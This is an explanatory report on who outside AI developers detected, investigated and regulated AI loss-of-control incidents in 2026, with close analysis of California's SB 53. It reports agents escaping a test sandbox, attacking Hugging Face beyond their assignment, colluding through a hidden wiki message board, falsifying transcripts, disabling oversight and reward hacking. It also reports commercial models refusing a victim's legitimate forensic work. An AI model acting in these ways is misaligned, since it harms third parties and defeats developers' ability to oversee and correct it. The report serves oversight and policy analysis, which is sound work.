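# Whether anyone besides AI developers produced safeguards against loss of control

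## What loss of control is and how to judge who produced a safeguard

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside the direction of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily correct or stop it. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) starts its history of the concern with a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good, who predicted a machine that would outdo people at every intellectual task. Good wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

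Theorists studied loss of control for decades. Legislators took it up as a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, built systems that write software, use the internet and work through long tasks alone. Companies that train the most capable general-purpose models are called frontier developers. Because they train and run their systems, they hold most of the means of making them safe. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or the harm of loss of control, from a laboratory technique to a legal duty. People disagree sharply about how many safeguards anyone other than the developers has produced.

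### Where the line falls

Part of that disagreement is about what "loss of control" means. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international survey of the evidence on AI risks, limits the term to scenarios in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a broader definition, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces. It covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and it doesn't mention permanence. A bill that the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 is broader still. According to a summary by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, it covers any system that deviates from established rules or operates beyond its intended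 scope. Read literally, that includes a coding assistant that edits a file it was told to leave alone.

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025) place scenarios on a scale instead of setting a single threshold. The scale combines severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) with persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They call harm "deviation" if people can contain it fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very expensive, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, and their example is human extinction.

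What counts as a safeguard depends on how loss of control is defined. In the strict sense, no loss of control has ever happened, so no safeguard has a record to examine. Almost every bug fix is a safeguard under the senators' definition. The European definition, which falls between the two, is the most useful for judging laws and tests because it includes a serious breakdown that people later manage to end. It does not include a single odd act in a laboratory. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, distinguishes such acts from loss of control and treats them as signs of tendencies that could contribute to it in a more capable system.

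Loss of control can also happen slowly. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's distinction between active loss of control, where the system undermines human control, and passive loss of control, where people stop exercising meaningful oversight. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), the passive kind can build up through drift and dependency without any single event. Testing a model before release does little to prevent this, since the fault lies in how institutions use the model. Most tests, reporting duties and shutdown measures address the active kind.

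### Misalignment, agents, deception and internal use

*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developer or user intends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a game-playing system that researchers trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a place rather than collect the coin, and nobody could have told the difference during training.

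Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but that people might also control a misaligned one through sufficient safety measures. A measure that restricts what a system can do therefore counts as a safeguard even if it doesn't change the system's aims.

An *agent* is an AI model connected to tools that carries out many steps by itself. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, for instance, can search the web and build a slide deck from what it finds. The tools matter as much as the model. An agent with access to cloud computing can set up new machines for itself, which a customer-service chatbot cannot do.

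*Deception* by a model is behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including beliefs about the model's own objectives and actions. The definition concerns outputs and their effects and assumes nothing about consciousness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a set of experiments in which researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it when asked.

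*Internal use* is a developer's own use of its model, before or without release to customers. A safeguard that begins at public release does not cover this use. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying that a small number of staff used one such model for research and that the company never meant it for the public. Internal use can also be very broad. According to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026.

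The evidence that these behaviours add up to a danger is still thin, and some of it is already old. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight properties, including strategic deception and autonomous replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". This grade reflects the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. None of the studies scored high on whether its findings carry over to real deployment. But the models they studied date from mid-2025 or earlier. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The event falls far short of the strict definition of loss of control, but it makes it harder to argue that such behaviour occurs only in artificial set-ups.

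### Why misuse is a separate problem

Misuse means that a person uses an AI system to do harm. The system may work exactly as the user wishes, and the fault lies with the user. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), ties misuse and loss of control to different choices by developers. A criminal's ability to use a model for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards around the model and how the developer tests them. The risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well anyone can see its inner workings, and whether the developer is willing, or required, to hold it back.

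Hacking shows why the separation matters. Suppose a gang asks a commercial model to help it break into a company's computers. The developer can train the model to refuse, screen customers before giving them access, watch for suspicious requests and close the gang's account. All of these measures are designed for cases where the person using the model has bad intentions.

The July break-in involved no such person. The user was OpenAI itself, which was measuring how well its models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the models were running under reduced safeguards and took actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Customer screening would have approved OpenAI, and there was no criminal account to close. Training a model to refuse hacking requests is also hard to reconcile with testing its hacking skill. The measures that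 might have helped were firmer isolation from the internet, monitoring of the channels through which the agents communicated, and someone ready to halt the run.

Some work addresses both misuse and loss of control. For example, a test of whether a model can copy itself to new servers is informative whether a criminal instructs the model to do it or the model does it uninstructed. But *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, states that misuse safeguards are not designed to resist intentional subversion by misaligned AI. The institute has separate teams for the two problems. A rule against AI-aided crime therefore counts as a safeguard against loss of control only if it would still help when no criminal is involved.

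### What developers do themselves

Any outside contribution has to be compared with what the companies already do. They train models towards intended behaviour, often with a written specification of how the model should act. They test models for dangerous capabilities and use "red teams", people or automated systems that look for failures. They monitor models in use, in part by reading the chain of thought, the text a model generates before it answers. Several also publish a safety framework, a document listing the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them.

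None of these safeguards is reliable yet. Models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, which weakens the tests. Business Standard, citing Axios, writes that some advanced internal models have shown signs of concealing their reasoning, which would weaken the monitoring too. Under the frameworks, each company sets its own risk limit and decides whether it has stayed within it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted in February that there is no established way to validate a developer's pre-release decision that a risk is acceptable.

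Developers can also slow down. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027, by at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. It also plans to try a 14-day wait between finishing an advanced model and using it in research on future ones. No authority ordered either step. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on Amodei's essay, describes both.

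### Four questions for every case

The outside contributions range from statutes to scientific surveys, and comparing them takes a fixed set of questions.

1. Who wrote the measure?
2. Who does the work?
3. Can anyone enforce it against an unwilling developer?
4. Did it change what a developer did?

The government that enacts a safeguard may not have devised it. Amodei's essay outlines a federal law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a 60- to 90-day wait before a new model may help to build the next. If Congress passed it, many of the ideas in the law would have come from a developer. David Sacks, who co-chairs the American president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford. One can reject his conclusion and still accept that the origin of a rule is worth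 tracing.

"Work" means testing, reading logs and doing research. A legislature can require an assessment of loss-of-control risk and leave all of this work to the developer. The assessment then meets a public demand but relies on the company's knowledge, and it may miss whatever the company overlooks.

The key word in the third question is "unwilling". When a company keeps a promise it wanted to keep, we learn little about whether it would keep it under commercial pressure. According to InfoCom, Amodei himself argues that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

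Effect is the hardest to establish, because a developer may have planned the same step anyway. Anthropic's delay came during a loud public debate about slowing down, and an observer could credit the debate, the company's own engineers or both. Amodei offers another explanation for such changes, which he calls a "race to the top". When job candidates tell rival firms that they chose Anthropic for a safety practice, the rivals take an interest in that practice. If he is right, some improvements that look like responses to public pressure were made to attract staff. Good evidence of effect would be a delayed release, a changed procedure or a corrected document that the developer itself attributes to the measure.

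The same actor can do well on one question and badly on another. After the July break-in, two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' conduct. They do well on the second question because they are outside OpenAI. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had requested the analysis and limited it to events between July 7 and July 13. The two groups were skilled and could judge independently, but they had no power to widen the inquiry. A regulator, by contrast, might have the power to impose fines but no engineers to do such an analysis.

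### Direct and indirect safeguards

A direct safeguard acts on the AI system or on the decision to run it. Examples include a test that catches a dangerous behaviour, a technique for containing an agent, and an order to stop training. The British institute's research on "control protocols" is also in this group. These protocols are safety measures designed to hold even if the AI system works against them. Researchers test them with a red team that uses a stand-in model to simulate a misaligned one. Such a technique protects people only if a developer adopts it.

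Disclosure and shared knowledge are indirect safeguards because they work only if someone acts on them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, for example, offer a scale of six warning levels, from no signs of loss of control at level 0 to a fundamental failure of control at level 5. The scale may help an official to recognise a pattern early and press a developer to act, but only if the official reads it, believes it and has some means of applying pressure. Incident reporting can also fail because, as Uuk and colleagues point out, the gravest incidents may be impossible to detect or recover from, and a report would then come too late to be useful.

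Indirect measures such as disclosure still matter. A developer's internal systems are often more capable than any that outsiders can examine, and without disclosure a legislature would hardly know what to order the developer to stop.

### Two rival answers

One view is that governments left the risk to the companies. Its supporters can point out that release decisions have no outside check and that the accord AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. Mail & Guardian's *Should humans control autonomous AI?* (2026), an opinion article, says the industry "relies largely on voluntary self-restraint". Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which have begun to ask for compulsory rules. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, sums up the eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slower pace as "no new laws, no real enforcement".

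People who accept this diagnosis want very different remedies. Amodei wants mandatory tests and speed limits. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

The other answer is that public and independent bodies have built real protections, though they are new. This view doesn't require the protections to be sufficient. Stix and colleagues observe that California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Code of Practice both name loss of control and attach duties to it. The British institute hires researchers to work on control and alignment and offers grants of up to £200,000 to academics and non-profits. METR and Redwood examined a serious incident within weeks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists safety evaluations, whistleblower protections and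 incident reporting among the measures that several jurisdictions have begun to introduce, but says they are too recent for anyone to know how useful they are.

Some of the conflict is only apparent, because California and the European Union had already made laws before the eleven weeks of autumn 2026 that the "no new laws" claim covers. But the two camps still disagree about what counts as a public safeguard. If a statute requires a developer to publish its own safety framework and follow it, the first camp considers this officially endorsed self-governance, while the second considers it a public safeguard because the company can no longer quietly drop its promise.

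## Who noticed and investigated the agent breakouts of 2026

Four cases from 2026 make it easier to judge the dispute over what counts as a public safeguard: the July breach of Hugging Face, the use of a German wiki as a message board, three breaches that Anthropic disclosed, and access to an Australian government health portal. In each case, somebody had to notice that agents were out of bounds, work out whose agents they were, and tell people who had no other way of knowing, and these tasks were often done by different people.

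### The breach of Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing two of its models on ExploitGym, which measures hacking skill. OpenAI intended the agents to have no internet access, but they gained it on July 8. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems and took credentials, some internal data and private code.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. Its security system, which uses language models to sort real alarms from noise, flagged the intrusion. The company says it cut the agents off on July 13, two days after the serious part of the attack began. Three days later, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had attacked it. It had already called in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement, but it didn't know whose model was responsible. It guessed that the model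 was either a commercial one that someone had tricked out of its restrictions or a freely downloadable one that had none, and it didn't list a developer's own test as a possible source.

When Hugging Face's staff investigated the escape, they sent the attack logs to commercial AI models for analysis. The models refused much of the work because their safety filters, meant to prevent misuse, couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines, and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

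OpenAI had more to go on, and had it much earlier. The technical report that OpenAI published on August 26 gives the dates of four warnings:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it.
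- On July 5, after agents had overloaded an internal service, a second alert led responders to discover that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline that day and resumed testing on July 7.
- On July 19 a third alert, about agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network, started the inquiry that led to Hugging Face.

The responders in June had seen the message board, but in early July the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know it existed or understand why it mattered. At that point, OpenAI had no one who both understood how the evidence fit together and had the authority to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

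Even the last step of the investigation depended on the victim, Hugging Face. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, nine days after the break-in began, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they got in touch again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison says his favourite detail is that OpenAI learned it was the attacker by asking Hugging Face to cancel credentials that it had already cancelled.

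OpenAI told the public the next day, writing that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally" (OpenAI, 2026). That statement fits the alert of July 19, but the alert concerned different activity, and OpenAI linked it to Hugging Face only after comparing information with the company. Anyone who read the July statement alone would have credited OpenAI with a detection that its August report doesn't support.

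The July statement also left gaps that others filled. A week later OpenAI added that the agents had used accounts on four other services, which it didn't name. Reuters was the first to report that one of them involved Modal, a cloud computing company. (A Modal customer had left an application open to the internet, and the agents used it as a staging post. Modal's own platform was intact.)

OpenAI says the guardrails on its commercial products would have recognised the attack as unsafe, but it had turned them off for the test.

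### What METR and Redwood could establish

METR and Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on the same day as OpenAI's own report. The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of these had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some reasoned that the attack was outside their assignment but joined anyway.

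Their work corrected OpenAI's account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had said in July that the agents went there for the solutions to the test. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers within hours of setting up the board, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automated scorer worked. They believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, but OpenAI had never switched on any such check. Hiding the answer key better would therefore not have removed the motive.

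The reviewers could say much less about OpenAI itself. OpenAI defined the dates, supplied the data and could strike out non-public information. By agreement, the inquiry left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well OpenAI had investigated, and how good its planned fixes were. The formal window opened on June 26, but nearly everything the reviewers read dated from July 7 or later, so the public learned of the missed warnings of May and June from OpenAI's own account. OpenAI also asked whether the nature of the test had contributed, which was a useful question but a more comfortable one for the company than those left out. The test had contributed. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

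The reviewers also couldn't run the research model behind about 95 per cent of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had blocked access to it. There were over a thousand very long transcripts, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, do most of the reading. They say they can't rule out that it misled them. The agents under study had falsified entries in at least 7 per cent of the transcripts, though every case the reviewers found was a small, obvious test.

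The review was still more than a formality. The reviewers took no payment, although they accepted computing credits worth roughly $400,000. Their first sample held only about 285 transcripts, and when they pointed out its gaps, OpenAI brought them back twice and supplied far more. They produced a good independent account of how the agents behaved, but the public still relies mainly on OpenAI for an account of the company's own conduct.

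### The German wiki

The review did not cover whether the July attack was part of a broader pattern. Nine days later, people with no access to OpenAI partly answered that question.

On September 4 a group called the Nightingale Collective published a report on DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) names the four researchers as Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. They rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and found that AI agents had been using the site as a message board, where they traded test answers and discussed how to get round their restrictions. Thousands of agents appear to have been posting there for weeks. SiliconANGLE puts the total at roughly 17,000 posts, while Ars Technica's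 *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-chosen names.

A human moderator spotted the agents' spam on the German wiki on June 2 and started cleaning it up, according to the timeline that Willison drew from the Nightingale report. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* is therefore wrong to claim that nobody noticed until late August. The agents had begun posting on May 24. Their activity surged on June 16, with about 13,000 edits in a week, and by June 19 they had noticed the deletions and were making backup copies of their pages.

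A moderator noticed the spam within nine days, but nobody told the public what it was for another three months. The moderator had little reason to suspect an AI company's experiment, even though about half of the agents used names suggesting a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" (Business Today, 2026). To the moderator, it looked like vandalism on an inactive website. The Nightingale researchers did suspect an experiment, and the edit history gave them enough information to investigate.

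It is less clear when OpenAI found out. The edits stopped on June 22, apart from a final burst on July 1 and 2, and Willison presumes that OpenAI had shut the agents down. If he is right, the company probably knew about the wiki more than two months before the public did, and weeks before its agents reached Hugging Face. The evidence is circumstantial, but on September 5 OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't publicly disclosed the episode. It also promised to publish a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, a commitment prompted by outside research published within the previous day.

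Others then searched for more affected websites. Fortune (2026) reported 12 more by September 9, and the next day Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers were still finding others. Researchers think these agents were a different group from the ones that attacked Hugging Face, because they had permission to use the web and didn't need to escape from anything. They wrote on sites where they shouldn't have, which is less serious than a break-in, but it went on for longer without anyone outside knowing the cause.

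### Anthropic's three breaches and the Medicare portal

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organisations. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of a developer breaking the news itself. The announcement came nine days after OpenAI's admission, and that scandal may have prompted Anthropic to check its own records, but the timing alone can't establish that. The count of three is Anthropic's own, and nobody without its records could confirm it.

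The Medicare case went more slowly. OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. OpenAI learned of it in August and reported it to the Australian government in September. The first delay was a failure of monitoring. Better alarms would shorten it but not the second delay, which depends on when a company decides to report an incident or is required to.

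Going by these dates, the government learned of the incident involving its own health portal from the company, about three months after it happened. This was the case in which a public authority was most likely to notice first.

### Who came first

The affected sites were the first outside OpenAI to notice trouble in two of the four cases, Hugging Face through its alarms and DseWiki through its moderator. The accounts of the other two, the Medicare portal and the three Anthropic breaches, begin with the developer. Hugging Face was the first to disclose its own breach publicly, the Nightingale researchers were the first to disclose the wiki incident, and Anthropic was the first to disclose its three breaches. No public authority was the first to notice or disclose any of the cases.

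The balance changes if we count affected sites instead of cases. Anthropic is then credited with three sites, outside researchers with the wiki and the dozen sites that turned up after it, and Reuters with Modal. Counting by case is more favorable to the developers, but I see no neutral reason to prefer either method, since one disclosure may cover many sites and one site may matter more than a dozen others.

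The record shows public authorities mostly receiving information about the incidents. Hugging Face had informed law enforcement by July 16, and the FBI declined to comment when Forlini asked about the case. After the wiki report, one Democrat in Congress promised hearings if the party wins the House in November (Fortune, 2026). The exception is the British AI Security Institute, which published a report on unsanctioned agent behaviour in its own cyber tests. Who first disclosed the incidents is a separate question from whether California or European Union rules required the companies to report any of them.

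Much of the outside detection was also a by-product of other work. Hugging Face built its alarms to catch intruders of any kind, and the wiki's moderator was removing spam. Only the Nightingale researchers and the volunteers who followed them set out to find stray AI agents, and they started after the damage had occurred.

### Whether the known cases are a fair sample

These findings come only from incidents that became public, which may not be typical. Outsiders can find agents only where agents leave public traces, as they did in the wiki's edit history. When a developer's monitoring catches an agent early and staff stop it, no one is harmed and the developer has little reason to announce it. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it has patched the "vast majority" of the reward hacks it has observed, meaning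 cases where a model finds an unintended route to a high score. If that is right, the four cases omit developers' successes and make developers look worse than they are.

But failures are missing too. OpenAI's technical report describes agents using other people's exposed credentials on Hugging Face in May, in work unrelated to the July attack. The public probably wouldn't have heard of this if the July breach hadn't forced an investigation. Volunteers found the dozen extra websites within days of starting to look, which also suggests that some failures go unreported. The four cases are therefore biased in both directions, and nobody can use them to estimate how often developers catch their own agents. The finding about OpenAI's monitoring doesn't depend on that estimate, because the company had warnings for weeks and let the tests go on, regardless of how many other agents it had caught.

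The absence of public authorities is a less certain finding, because a regulator may receive a confidential report and keep quiet about it, and so not appear in a count of who told the public. After the wiki report, Alex Bores, a member of New York's State Assembly, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the European Union.

Developers can reply to the whole comparison that only they hold the logs, and this reply has considerable merit. Hugging Face couldn't identify the attackers, though it could reconstruct what they did on its servers. The Nightingale researchers could read what agents wrote but not the instructions behind it. Only OpenAI's transcripts could show why 700 agents joined an attack, and METR and Redwood learned the reason because OpenAI gave them access.

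Outsiders struggle to investigate because only the developer can read the logs. That does less to excuse slow detection, since OpenAI held the logs throughout and Hugging Face still noticed the break-in a week before OpenAI did. Outside investigators could also be given access to the logs, just as air-crash investigators can demand the flight recorder. METR has called for independent inquiries into serious incidents that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and test whether the planned fixes address the cause. The Decoder reports that such an inquiry could take weeks or months and would need deep access to the developer's systems.

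For now, outsiders get that access only when developers invite them, and this affects their work. Wijk and colleagues write that they were aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. They stand by their findings but acknowledge that this concern influenced judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction.

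## California's duty to report deceptive models and loss of control

Since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers to tell the state about certain cases of loss of control and certain cases in which a model deceives them. With such a duty, the public would no longer have to wait for a developer to admit an incident or a victim to report it. Yet a state official said the breach of Hugging Face didn't have to be reported. The law's wording largely explains why, and legislators changed some of the most important words in the summer of 2025.

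### Whom the law covers and what they must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers have extra duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework, but every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents.

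That term depends on another, "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or doing something unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
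- evading the control of its developer or user

The last item plainly describes loss of control, but a model that escapes its developer's control creates a catastrophic risk only if a disaster on that scale is a foreseeable result.

There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model works), or their alteration or removal, results in death or bodily injury.
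2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, under conditions that the statute sets out.

The reporting threshold for loss of control is much lower than the one for catastrophe, because a single injury, such as a broken arm, meets it. Loss of control that leads only to stolen data doesn't meet it, however much data is stolen. Only the deception clause can require a developer to report before anyone is harmed.

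### The deception clause, condition by condition

An event has to meet every one of these conditions:

- **A frontier model.** Developers may report incidents with smaller models, but they don't have to.
- **Deceptive techniques.** The statute has no definition of these. A model that falsifies its own activity log fits the ordinary meaning. A model that breaks through a firewall has defeated a control, but it hasn't necessarily deceived anyone.
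- **Against the developer.** Deceiving a customer or an outside company doesn't count.
- **To subvert controls or monitoring.** A false claim to have finished a task is not enough unless it helps the model escape supervision. The word "to" also suggests a purpose, and lawyers could argue at length about what counts as a purpose in a model.
- **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.** Researchers build tests to provoke deception, and without this exemption they might have to file a report whenever a test worked. The exemption does not cover everything that happens during a test of something else.
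- **In a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.** The deception has to show that an event with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage has become materially more likely. The statute gives no baseline and no method of measurement.

The final condition is the hardest to apply. A developer that catches a model tampering with logs can check most of the other conditions against its records, but it has to forecast risk to judge this one. It may honestly conclude that the risk barely rose and file no report, and outsiders would probably never learn that it had considered the question.

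### Deadlines, secrecy and penalties

A developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

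Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* page. The moderator who cleaned up the German wiki could in theory have filed a report, but would have had to explain why strange spam met one of the four definitions. Cal OES must review reports from developers but does not have to review reports from the public.

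The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Starting in January 2027, Cal OES must also write a yearly summary without company names. Secrecy makes sense because a description of how an agent escaped could endanger other systems with the same weakness. But it also means an outsider who hears of no reports can't tell whether there were no incidents or companies failed to report them.

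The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. It applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer has a duty to report but faces no fine under the act for failing to do so. For a company at the revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. A large developer can also incur the penalty by making materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk or by failing to follow its own safety framework, so it can break the law during an incident it had no duty to report.

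The act also protects whistleblowers, mainly employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to address the problem, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. If a developer punishes such an employee and the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it.

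Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing who is eligible. An engineer who trains models and discovers a cover-up may not qualify. "Illusion" somewhat overstates the problem, because California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of the act. Those employees lack protection when they report a danger that involves no violation.

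### How legislators narrowed the text

SB 53 is the smaller successor to SB 1047, a 2024 bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. Under SB 1047, developers would have had to prepare safety protocols before training, be able to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. A new state board would have overseen the rules. Fines could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 per cent for repeat offences. Developers would have had 72 hours to report incidents, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

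Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He wrote that focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be as dangerous. He also wrote that regulation needed a better empirical basis. Eight members of Congress from California had urged him to intervene, calling the concerns behind the bill hypothetical.

Newsom then asked for advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June and summed up its approach as "trust but verify". In July, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was rebuilding SB 53 around the group's recommendations.

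The July version of the bill was much broader than the law Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, gives the earlier wording.

| Provision | July 2025 | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Causes death, injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Causes death or injury |
| Access to weights | Any unauthorised access, alteration or removal | Only if death or injury results |
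| Deception | Deceptive subversion of controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it | Same, but must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Catastrophic risk | Over 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage, from an incident, scheme or course of conduct | Over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Summaries go to Cal OES in confidence |

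The committee's next analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025) and written for a hearing on September 11, lists further cuts. The top penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the bill no longer required independent audits from 2030 or gave contractors whistleblower protection. The committee explains the changes as a response to "opposition concerns", while Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic, however, supported the bill, while several trade associations opposed it or demanded amendments.

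One change, halving the casualty threshold, widened the definition of catastrophic risk. But nearly every change made a report less likely for events that physically hurt nobody, like the known agent breakouts so far.

### The Hugging Face breach under the four definitions

The definition covering model weights requires an injury. The published accounts of the Hugging Face incident describe stolen credentials, internal data and private code, but no injury. Unless someone was injured, the incident doesn't meet this definition, even if the agents also copied AI models that Hugging Face hosts.

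The agents' behaviour matches two items on the statute's list, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control. But the accounts describe no harm close to the 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage that the statute requires for a catastrophe.

*Loss of control.* There is a decent argument that the agents' escape was loss of control in the European sense. California's definition requires death or bodily injury, so the breach doesn't qualify here either. It would very probably have qualified under the July text, since stealing a company's credentials and private code can fairly be described as "damage to rights in money or property".

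The definition covering deception is the only one that leaves much to argue about. The prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol were presumably both above the computing threshold. METR and Redwood found that agents had falsified entries in some transcripts, and falsifying a record that OpenAI relies on is a deceptive technique against the developer. It is less clear whether the agents did this to subvert monitoring, because the known cases were only small tests.

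The exemption for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because it covers tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was running a test designed to elicit hacking.

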